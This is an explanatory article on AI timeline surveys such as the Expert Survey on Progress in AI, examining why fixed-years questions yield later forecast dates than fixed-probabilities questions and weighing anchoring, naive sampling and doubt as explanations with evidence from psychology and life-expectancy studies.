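# How the years named in AI timeline surveys affect the answers

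## What does an AI timeline survey ask, and where do the years come in?

An AI timeline survey asks people when they expect artificial intelligence to reach some level of ability, and how sure they are. The respondents may be AI researchers, people with a good forecasting record, or members of the public. The long-running Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) was conducted by the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts and skilled forecasters repeatedly. News reports and policy papers usually reduce the results to a single year, by which the respondents, taken together, think AI is as likely as not to have reached the level in question.

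There are two common ways to ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, though each survey defines AGI for itself. A fixed-years question names a year and asks for a probability, such as how likely AGI is by the end of 2035 or by the end of 2055. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks for a year, such as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Both are about the same belief, so the answers ought to be consistent, but often they are not, and the resulting dates can be decades apart.

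### The probability curve

A person's probability curve, F(t), gives the chance, in their opinion, that AGI will have arrived by the end of year t. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. The curve never falls, because AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2055. It doesn't have to reach 100%. If someone sees a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, their curve levels off at 80%, and no year is a correct answer when a survey asks them when the chance reaches 90%.

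In a fixed-years question, the survey writer names a year and the respondent gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, the writer gives the probability and the respondent names the year. A named year can be a date (2035) or a distance (in ten years). The horizon is the number of years between the day of the survey and the named year. "By the end of 2035" has a horizon of nine years in December 2026 and five in December 2030. "In ten years" always has a horizon of ten years, but the date it refers to moves later each time someone runs the survey.

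Most surveys report the 50% date, which is the year at which the curve reaches 50%. One question in a spring 2026 LEAP round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The 80% is how reliable the model has to be, so it is part of the event and not a point on the curve. The median 50% date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and 2037 among the public.

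Because the curve cannot fall, one answer limits the others. If m is a person's 50% date, then F(t) is at most 50% for every year before m and at least 50% for every year after it. Someone whose 50% date is 2045 can therefore give 2% or 45% for 2035, but cannot give 60% without contradicting themselves. More dates can narrow the range. If the same person also says the chance reaches 10% in 2032, their answer for 2035 must be between 10% and 50%.

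The rule also applies to groups. Leaving ties aside, the people who give AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045 are the same people whose 50% date is 2045 or earlier. So if half of one group gives a 50% date of 2045 or earlier, half of a similar group should give AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045. Researchers can therefore check whether the two forms of the question produce consistent answers without asking anyone both.

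### What counts as arrival

The ESPAI asks about the timing of two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), both definitions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

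The survey's dates for the two events are decades apart, even though the events sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in September 2026, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives them as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Writers who quote a date from the survey mostly choose the earlier one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined 20 articles that cited the 2023 round. Seven gave a date for either event, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

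HLMI has not always meant the same thing. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term for their own questionnaire because existing labels such as AGI would have tied it to particular camps. They applied it to any machine that could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". That is a lower bar than outperforming humans at every task, so other things being equal, people should expect a machine to clear it sooner. The two meanings are easy to mix up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, first describe the ESPAI's HLMI correctly, as machines outperforming humans at every task, but in a later chapter they wrongly attach the "typical human" wording to the ESPAI's results.

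### How the two forms came into use

Early polls asked each respondent for a single best guess about timing, not for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom reprint one that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to get computing with "intelligence at adult human level", and plotted the answers at 5, 10, 20 and 50 years and beyond. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, the audience used voting devices to say the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The choices were within 10 years, 11 to 25, 26 to 50, more than 50, and never; 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. The spread of answers shows how much respondents disagree with one another, but a single answer doesn't show how unsure a respondent is, so it can't be used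 to draw that person's probability curve.

Small surveys at conferences introduced fixed probabilities. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at one meeting to name the years by which they thought human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median 50% date among the 35 respondents was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom kept close to that wording in 2012 and 2013, partly to compare results. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two linked conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". For each of the three probabilities, they picked a year from a list running from 2012 to 5000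 or ticked a box marked "never".

The medians for all respondents were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean for 50% was much later, 2081, because nobody could answer earlier than 2012 but a few people answered very late. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, and 28 (16.5%) did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. This makes the published dates somewhat early, especially the one for 90%, because "never" is in effect a later answer than any year on the list.

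The first ESPAI, in 2016, used both forms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Recent surveys about HLMI had fixed the probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had tended to fix the years, and the ESPAI team drew on both. Some respondents gave the years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. The team estimated a whole curve from each respondent's three points. Grace and colleagues called the two sets of questions "logically equivalent", except that they pick out different points on that curve.

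### Where the named years come from

Nothing about the curve makes 2035 a better year to ask about than 2034 or 2037. Survey writers mostly choose round numbers, or a period their readers plan over. The ESPAI uses round numbers. In 2023 these were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for FAOL but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, as Adamczewski points out, so the named years differ even within one survey. They also differ between rounds, because ten years ahead meant 2026 for people who answered in 2016 and 2033 for those who answered in 2023.

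Surveys about world affairs often use planning periods. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) collected strategists' expectations for the next ten years, and its *Welcome to 2036* (2026) did the same a year later. In both surveys, 40% of respondents foresaw another world war, although the second covered a period ending one year later.

A current example from AI policy is a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published in July 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, some incomplete, which CFR gathered between 30 April and 16 June from its members and a network of partner institutes. Nearly every item in the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, uses the date "by 2035". Respondents judged, for example, how concentrated the ability to build leading AI systems would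 be by then, how far countries would have agreed on common rules, and who would be setting standards. Brandt and Segal offer the results as a sketch of possible futures around which governments, businesses and civic leaders can build strategies, and a year about a decade away suits that purpose. One item refers instead to "the next decade", which runs to the middle of 2036. This inconsistency hardly matters for planning, but it might matter for a respondent who expects something to change very fast around 2035.

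The CFR survey refers to a named year throughout, but it is not a timeline survey in the usual sense because it has no question about when AGI or anything like it will arrive. CFR told respondents to treat leading AI as a moving target and to picture it as it would be in 2035. On the two main questions, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how concentrated or fragmented things would be, not how probable. When CFR reports that 54% expect the most advanced capabilities to spread to dozens of states and other actors, the figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of that outcome.

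One item comes close to a fixed-years question. It asks how likely it is that a binding treaty on advanced AI, with some means of verification or enforcement, will be in force by 2035. Respondents choose one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so each gives only a rough probability for one year. That isn't enough to work out a 50% date for the treaty. A survey would have to ask for that date directly, or ask about enough years to estimate when the probability reaches 50%.

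### Framing effects and the split-sample experiment

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two logically equivalent wordings of a question. The idea comes from psychology, and Grace and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 paper for it. Researchers test for framing effects with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different wording. With enough people, the groups hold much the same beliefs on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

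The 2023 ESPAI gave half of its 2,778 respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, each person stayed with one form for the whole survey, to reduce confusion. The fixed-years group put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Because nobody answered in both forms, the experiment cannot show whether any single researcher would give contradictory answers. It also cannot show which group was closer to the truth. Grace and colleagues say they do not know, and they gave the two forms equal weight.

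One possible cause of the framing effect is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. The framing effect is a pattern in the answers, so finding it does not establish that anchoring is the cause. Both forms of the question show people numbers. One shows years and the other shows 10%, 50% and 90%, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents also saw a list of years that began with the current one.

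This matters outside the survey literature because policy papers often quote one headline date and seldom mention which form of question produced it. Sarma and colleagues give 2047 for HLMI in their summary without saying that the figure combines answers to both forms of the question. They note only in a footnote that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

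## Do people give later dates when the survey names the years?

AI researchers give later dates when the survey names the years, at least when the question is about machines doing human work. Those who answered fixed-years questions gave later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds and in a separate 2019 survey of researchers. In 2023, their 50% date for HLMI was twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities group's. But one study used both forms to ask about the first AI system with subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the 50% dates.

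### The size of the gap

Grace and colleagues used a regression on the 2016 ESPAI data to estimate how much answers to the HLMI question depended on the form of the question and on the respondent's gender, citation count, seniority and region of undergraduate study. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years from the survey to each person's 50% date. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.341, which means multiplying the number of years by e^−0.341, or about 0.71. People with similar backgrounds therefore gave dates about 29% closer in that form. For someone who would say 40 years in the fixed-years form, the regression predicts about 28 years in the fixed-probabilities form.

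That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.168 and a 95% confidence interval running from 1% closer to 49% closer. The p-value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Where people had studied made a much bigger difference than the form of the question: those who had studied in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as those who had studied in Asia. But Grace and colleagues saw effects of the question's form in all their prediction questions, not only the one about HLMI, and also in the pilot studies they ran beforehand.

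The 2016 survey's HLMI question probably named 10, 20 and 40 years, although the paper on that round lists 10, 25 and 50. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, give the years as 10, 20 and 40 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In the paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues explain that the earlier surveys used 40 instead of 50 by mistake, and that they kept it so that the rounds would stay consistent.

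Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019 and gave some respondents a corrected version in March 2020. They wrote to everyone who had published at the 2018 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, and 289 people gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. Their definition, which was easier to meet than the ESPAI's, required machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-years form named 10, 20 and 50 years, and the fixed-probabilities form used 10%, 50% and 90%.

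A regression much like the earlier one gave a coefficient of −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, timelines in the fixed-probabilities form were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter (95% confidence interval 17% to 61%). Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 57% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of the significant results in their regressions would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With many factors in a regression, one or two will look important by chance. The warning matters less for the form of the question than for most other factors, because the 2016 survey had already found the same effect.

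For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, but the 49 whose HLMI answers they could match got the same form both times. This made sense for studying how opinions had changed in three years, because a different form could also have changed their answers. But it means the survey can't show how one person responds to both forms, so all the evidence on AI researchers still comes from comparing different people.

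According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 ESPAI round are identical to those from 2016 and 2022. In the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, the fixed-years form again gave later predictions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, roughly 850 in each form, and the 50% date was 34 years away in one form and 17 in the other.

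That 17-year gap is slightly more than the 10 to 15 years that the RAND report allows for in a footnote. It is also more than the 13 years by which the combined date for HLMI moved between 2022 and 2023, as Grace and colleagues report in their abstract. But even the later of the two 2023 dates, 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 date, 37 years away, so the 2023 respondents expected HLMI sooner whichever form one uses.

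The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 people had responded before AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The headline results from that round give only one date for each event, so they can't show whether the gap between the forms has narrowed since 2023.

In the same terms, the dates in the fixed-probabilities form were 29% closer in 2016, 43% closer in 2019 and 50% closer in 2023. These figures are not good evidence that the effect is growing, because the first two describe individual respondents after allowing for their backgrounds, while the third compares two aggregate curves. The confidence intervals for 2016 and 2019 also mostly overlap. The effect was in the same direction in all three surveys, and it is probably large enough to matter to anyone who quotes a date.

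### What the 2023 respondents answered about HLMI

Adamczewski explains that to calculate a group's 50% date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. The median answers summarize what respondents said before either step.

The 2023 medians for HLMI and FAOL were as follows.

| Event | Fixed-probabilities form: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years form: chance within each number of years |
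|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

Each number is the median answer to a separate question. The median respondent can differ from one question to the next, so a row of the table isn't any single person's probability curve. The medians from the two forms should still agree. The fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance of HLMI is 20 years, so the fixed-years group's median answer for 20 years should be about 50%.

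One group's answers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50%, and the other's put it at 30%. This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, because both groups' answers apply directly to the 20-year mark. A journalist could use the same survey to report either figure as the researchers' view.

The fixed-probabilities group gave no direct answer for 10 or 40 years, but its other answers give a range for each. Its median chance reaches 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years, so it must be between 10% and 50% at 10 years. By the same reasoning, it must be between 50% and 90% at 40 years. The fixed-years medians are 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, which are the bottom of these ranges.

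Drawing straight lines between the points gives a more definite comparison. Ten years is a third of the way from 5 to 20 years, so the line from 10% to 50% gives about 23%. Forty years is two thirds of the way from 20 to 50 years, so the line from 50% to 90% gives about 77%.

| Years ahead | Fixed-probabilities form (straight lines) | Fixed-years form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% | 13 points |
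| 20 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 40 | 77% | 50% | 27 points |

The fixed-years answers are lower at every horizon. The figures of 23% and 77% are rough because a realistic curve would bend between the points, but no curve within the limits above could bring them below the fixed-years answers.

The gap looks much the same in years. The median chance reaches 10% after 5 years in one form and 10 years in the other, and 50% after 20 and 40 years. The aggregate dates of 17 and 34 years also differ by a factor of two, so curve fitting didn't create the gap, although it does affect the headline date.

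The survey team's handling of unusual answers doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Some people in the fixed-probabilities group typed "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues counted these answers as 100 million years. Leaving them out would have made that group's dates too early, as happened with Müller and Bostrom's averages. Grace and colleagues did remove sets of answers in which the probability fell for later dates, since the probability that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. But only 196 of the 2,778 participants (7%) gave such answers to any question, which is probably too few to account for a gap of this size.

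### Full automation of labor, single occupations and narrower tasks

The raw answers about FAOL point the same way but much less clearly. At 50 years, interpolating linearly between the fixed-probabilities group's answers gives about 23%, compared with a median of 10% in the fixed-years group. But the fixed-probabilities figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the two groups' answers are only just compatible. At 10 and 20 years the answers don't conflict, because a chance that takes 40 years to reach 10% can be 0% after 10 years and 2% after 20.

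The named years are part of the reason. The fixed-probabilities group typically expected an even chance of FAOL in 70 years, but the last year named in the fixed-years form was 50 years away. The fixed-years group typically gave a 10% chance by then, so any 50% date for this group depends on how an analyst extends the curve beyond the last answer. The sample was also smaller, with 774 people answering the FAOL question across both forms.

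Questions about single occupations allow a fairer comparison. Before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The combined forecast for retail salespeople in 2016 gave a 50% date of 2031, about 15 years away. Named years of 10, 20 and 50 years ahead fall on both sides of that date, so the two forms of the question cover much of the same period. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found the effect in all the questions that asked for a forecast, including these.

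Those questions included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Only 24 to 52 people gave a forecast for each one. An even split would leave 12 to 26 people answering each form of the question, far too few to measure the effect for any single milestone. A pattern across many milestones is more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than 32 independent experiments would provide, because each respondent answered about several milestones and always in the same form. If one group were slightly more optimistic by chance, many of the comparisons would shift together.

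The 2023 round had about 250 forecasts for each of 39 tasks, roughly 125 in each form. Grace and colleagues again observed the effect, but they illustrate it with HLMI, and the dates they report for the tasks combine both forms. It is therefore reasonable to expect fixed-years questions to give later dates for AI milestones in general, but not to assume that the dates will always be twice as far away.

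### Subjective experience, and the public's answers

The surveys above all asked AI researchers what machines will be able to do. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. They defined subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of ...", including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. In one form of the question, respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the other, they gave the probability at the time of the survey, by 2034 and by 2100.

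| Group | Median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance in 2024, by 2034 and by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 25% and 70% |
| American public | 2030, 2050 and 2075 | 5%, 30% and 60% |

To compare the forms, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and took the date at which it reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the forms (p = 0.882). If the form had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in their data would occur about 88% of the time.

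The raw medians don't show the ESPAI's pattern either. In the ESPAI, the fixed-years answers about HLMI were lower than the fixed-probabilities answers at every horizon. Here they were higher for 2034 and lower for 2100. For 2034, the fixed-years answers were 25% among researchers and 30% among the public, while a straight line between 2030 and 2050 puts both groups' fixed-probabilities answers at about 18%. For 2100, the fixed-years answers were 70% among researchers and 60% among the public, while the fixed-probabilities answers imply 90% for researchers and at least 90% for the public.

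Much of the disagreement about 2100 may come from a flaw in the fixed-probabilities form, which did not let respondents answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues point out that this may have made the dates in that form earlier and less reliable. In a separate question, the median chance respondents gave that AI will never have subjective experience was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. So at least half of the public had to name a year for a 90% chance even though no year fit their views.

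The missing option makes the lack of a gap at 50% more surprising. Any effect it had there would have made the fixed-probabilities dates earlier and so helped to produce the usual pattern.

A factor of two like the one in the 2023 ESPAI would be hard to miss among some 1,400 respondents if the fitted curves put the 50% dates in roughly the right place. But the fixed-years form named no date between 2034 and 2100, and for both groups the median chance passes 50% in that gap. A straight line would put the crossing at about 2071 for researchers, two decades later than the 2050 they gave in the other form. A curve that rises quickly after 2034 and then flattens could put it close to 2050. The finding of no difference therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves between 2034 and 2100. It shows that the effect may not be universal, but it is weaker evidence than the ESPAI's direct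 comparison at 20 years.

If the effect really was absent, the kind of expert surveyed is unlikely to be the reason, because Dreksler and colleagues drew their researchers from people who had published in 2022 at the same six venues that the 2023 ESPAI used. Their survey asked about a different event and named different years, which it gave as calendar dates rather than as numbers of years from the present. Respondents in the fixed-years form also had to give a probability for the present day, which the ESPAI never requested. One study cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

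Dreksler and colleagues did not ask the public when machines would be able to do all human work, so their survey can't show whether the public would give later dates for HLMI in a fixed-years question, as AI researchers do. The effect may extend beyond AI researchers, though. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues cite work by Joe Tidwell, Thomas Wallsten and others on how people forecast uncertain quantities, which also found differences between the two forms of question.

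## Why would a named year change the answer?

There are many possible reasons why naming a year would change people's answers, but fewer that explain the direction of the change. In the 2023 answers about HLMI, the fixed-years group gave lower chances at 10, 20 and 40 years. The main candidate explanations draw on experiments about subjects other than AI, such as the length of a river, the populations of countries and how long people expect to live.

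### Anchoring

Anchoring is the obvious candidate, since people see years in a fixed-years question before they answer it. Tversky and Kahneman describe the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, then asked about a quantity such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

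Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), worked out how to measure the pull. One group made estimates without any anchor. The researchers then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and used them as low and high anchors for other people. Their anchoring index is

(median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

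The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the length of the Mississippi, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles with an anchor of 70 and 1,500 miles with an anchor of 2,000. The two anchors were 1,930 miles apart and the medians they produced were 1,200 miles apart, so the index is about 0.62. The same formula gives 0.36 for the United Nations question. If the index for AI dates were 0.5, moving an anchor from 10 years away to 40 years away would move the typical estimate by 15 years. Anchoring is strong enough to produce a gap like the one in 2023.

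Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Lee and Morewedge (2021) measure the shortfall against the range of values a person finds plausible. On that view, someone with a wide range can end up far from their own midpoint, and AI researchers have very wide ranges. In the 1990s, Gretchen Chapman, Eric Johnson, Fritz Strack, Thomas Mussweiler and others developed a second account, in which people recall selectively. People asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles think of things that make it seem long, and those things are still on their minds when they estimate its length.

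Selective recall seems to predict the wrong direction for AI. Someone considering whether HLMI will exist within 20 years should think of reasons why it might, which should raise the probability they give. The fixed-years form would then give earlier dates than the other form, but it gives later ones.

Insufficient adjustment is harder to apply because the anchor in a fixed-years question is a year and the answer is a probability, whereas both were percentages in the wheel experiment. Tversky and Kahneman considered this kind of question, using the value of a stock index on a given day instead of a date. They suggested that people asked for a value for a given probability start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it. People asked for a probability for a given value may start from that value or from even odds. They argued that either starting point should lead to probabilities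 closer to 50%.

They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high, which are odds of 9 to 1 against or in favor. A second group saw the median of those values for each quantity and judged the odds that it was too high. If the form of the question made no difference, this group should also have given odds of 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75% rather than 90%.

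For HLMI, this pull toward even odds would make the fixed-years group's answer higher than the other group's at 10 years, about the same at 20 and lower at 40. Only the 40-year answers fit this pattern. The 20-year answers are the hardest to explain this way, because a probability that starts at 50% is already at even odds, yet the fixed-years median was 30%.

The percentages named in the fixed-probabilities form might also influence a careless respondent's answer in years. But the median answers in years were all smaller numbers than those percentages, so any such influence would have made the dates later and narrowed the gap.

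One version of anchoring does fit the direction of the gap. People who have to supply a year might start from the present and not move far enough into the future, which would make all the fixed-probabilities dates too early. This is plausible, but it differs from what Tversky and Kahneman proposed for that form, and it was chosen after the results were known. If anchoring can explain a gap in either direction, depending on which number an analyst takes as the anchor, the gap is not much evidence for anchoring.

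### Producing a range and judging one

Coming up with a date may be a different mental task from judging a date someone else has supplied, even if both draw on the same knowledge. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) explains how the two tasks could differ without any anchor. In its example, someone who doesn't know the population of Burma might think of four other Asian countries whose populations they do know.

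This person can estimate the chance that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people by counting how many of the four countries have populations in that range. If one does, the estimate is 25%. Four countries give only a rough estimate, but the method is about right on average.

The same person would use the middle of the four figures as a range they are 50% sure of. A sample of four usually misses the very large and very small countries, so the range comes out too narrow, and it is often centred in the wrong place. Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% range made this way would contain the true figure only about 34% of the time. They call the model naïve sampling, because people treat the few cases they remember as if they represented all the others perfectly.

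A simulation with United Nations data on 188 countries gave more extreme results. When the simulated person recalled three countries, ranges that should have been 100% certain contained the true population only about half the time. The researchers then ran an experiment with 40 students. Half produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty, and the other half judged how likely those same ranges were to be right. As the model predicted, the students who produced ranges were much more overconfident. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), by the same three psychologists, reports two further experiments in which the overconfidence nearly disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

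An AI researcher who answers in the fixed-probabilities form might similarly think of a few ways HLMI could come about, put a rough date on each, and use the spread of those dates as their range. Their 10% date would then be too late and their 90% date too early, but their 50% date would not be biased in either direction. Someone judging named years would avoid this mistake, and their answers would form a flatter curve. So the two curves should cross near the 50% date, with the fixed-years probabilities higher before the crossing and lower after it.

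A difference in spread would make the fixed-years HLMI answers higher at the 10-year mark and equal to the others at the 20-year mark, but they are lower at both. In both forms, the median chance takes four times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%. Judging by these points, the two curves have the same shape, but the fixed-years curve is stretched over twice the time, which a difference in spread can't produce.

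The 2024 survey about AI systems with subjective experience looks closer to what Hansson and colleagues would expect, because its two sets of answers did cross. Tversky and Kahneman's pull toward even odds would produce the same pattern. But the lack of a "never" option may have contributed, and it would be odd if people's memories worked differently for subjective experience and HLMI. Narrow ranges may well be a real feature of fixed-probabilities answers to AI questions, but they can't explain why the HLMI dates are so much earlier.

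### Doubting the claim

A fixed-years question contains a claim, for example that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. Scientists in particular may be reluctant to give such a claim much credence without good evidence, so they may give it 0% or another low probability. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents name the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived, so they have to accept that the chance will reach 50% at some point and decide only when.

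This default to doubt would lower the fixed-years answers at every horizon, as happened with HLMI. If it worked mainly through people who reject the claim outright, there should also be many 0% answers. We can't get their exact number from the percentiles Adamczewski gives for the 2023 survey, but we can put limits on it.

| Event and horizon | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Share answering 0% |
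|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | between 15% and 50% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | under 15% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | under 15% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | at least 50% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | between 15% and 50% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | between 15% and 50% |

At least half of the respondents gave full automation no chance within 10 years in their FAOL answers. This gives the idea little support, because the fixed-probabilities group was also very doubtful about the near future, so zeros at 10 years are about what we would expect from either form of the question.

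The HLMI answers are a better test because the two groups disagree there, and the zeros explain little of the disagreement. The gap between the groups grows with the horizon, while zeros become less common. At 20 years, discarding the lowest 15% of the fixed-years answers would remove every zero and some other answers. Interpolation between the published percentiles suggests that the median would then rise from 30% to about 40%, still well short of the other group's 50%.

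The confident respondents also gave lower probabilities when the question named the years. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least 15% of people gave HLMI a 90% chance of existing within 15 years. If the fixed-years group held the same beliefs, at least 15% of them should have given it a 90% or higher chance of existing within 20 years. But the 85th percentile of their answers was only 75%. So if doubt is the cause, it must be a mild doubt that affects nearly everyone, including people who think HLMI is coming soon.

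A 0% answer also may not mean that the respondent rejects the claim. Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, looked at a survey of more than 37,000 people over 50 in 15 countries, who estimated their chance of living for another 11 to 15 years or so. The share who answered 0% ranged from 1.6% in Greece to 9.8% in Poland, and Comerford argues that such differences come partly from how people habitually use the scale. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, similarly suspects that many of the people who answered 0% or 1% to the survey's question on human extinction might really have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

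Research on life expectancy shows that question wording can change forecasts outside AI. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013), Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age or older, and others for the chance that they would die at that age or younger. One probability is 100% minus the other, so the two wordings should give the same life expectancy. Across three studies with about 2,300 respondents, answers to the question about living implied life expectancies 7.4 to 9.2 years longer than answers to the question about dying.

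The Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022) summarizes studies that asked people about their chances of living to, or dying by, age 85. In the first study, which had 1,444 American participants, people who answered about living gave an average chance of 55% that they would be alive at 85, and people who answered about dying gave an average chance of 68% that they would be dead. These figures add up to 123%, but they would add up to less than 100% if people doubted whatever claim they were asked about. In the second study, the figures were 52% and 70%, which add up to 122%.

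So naming an outcome made it seem more likely. The third study suggests that the reason was selective recall, which some psychologists also use to explain anchoring. Participants listed the thoughts that had gone into their estimate for age 85, and those who had answered about living listed more thoughts about living than the others did. The named ages themselves don't seem to have acted as anchors, since starting with age 55, 65 or 75 made no difference to the results of the first study.

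Payne and colleagues named ages in both of their wordings, so their studies can't show what happens when people supply the age themselves. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, tested both wordings, with and without named ages, among 417 British adults. Some participants gave the chance that they would live to, or die by, the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the researchers fitted a curve to find the age at which the chance of having died reached 50%. Others gave the age they expected to live to or die by.

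When the question named ages, the wording about dying lowered people's estimates of their life expectancy by six or seven years, much as in the earlier studies. When people supplied the age themselves, the same wording raised their estimates by three years, and a larger survey of the British public found a smaller difference in the same direction. The answers to the wording about dying are the closest parallel to AI timelines, because death, like HLMI, is an event that hasn't happened yet. With that wording, people who saw named ages put their death nine years earlier than people who supplied an age, whereas in AI surveys people who see named years put HLMI later.

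The participants weren't especially inclined to answer 0% either. Among those under 65 who estimated their chances for that age, 21 were certain they would reach it. Eighteen of them had answered 100% to the question about living, and only three had answered 0% to the question about dying.

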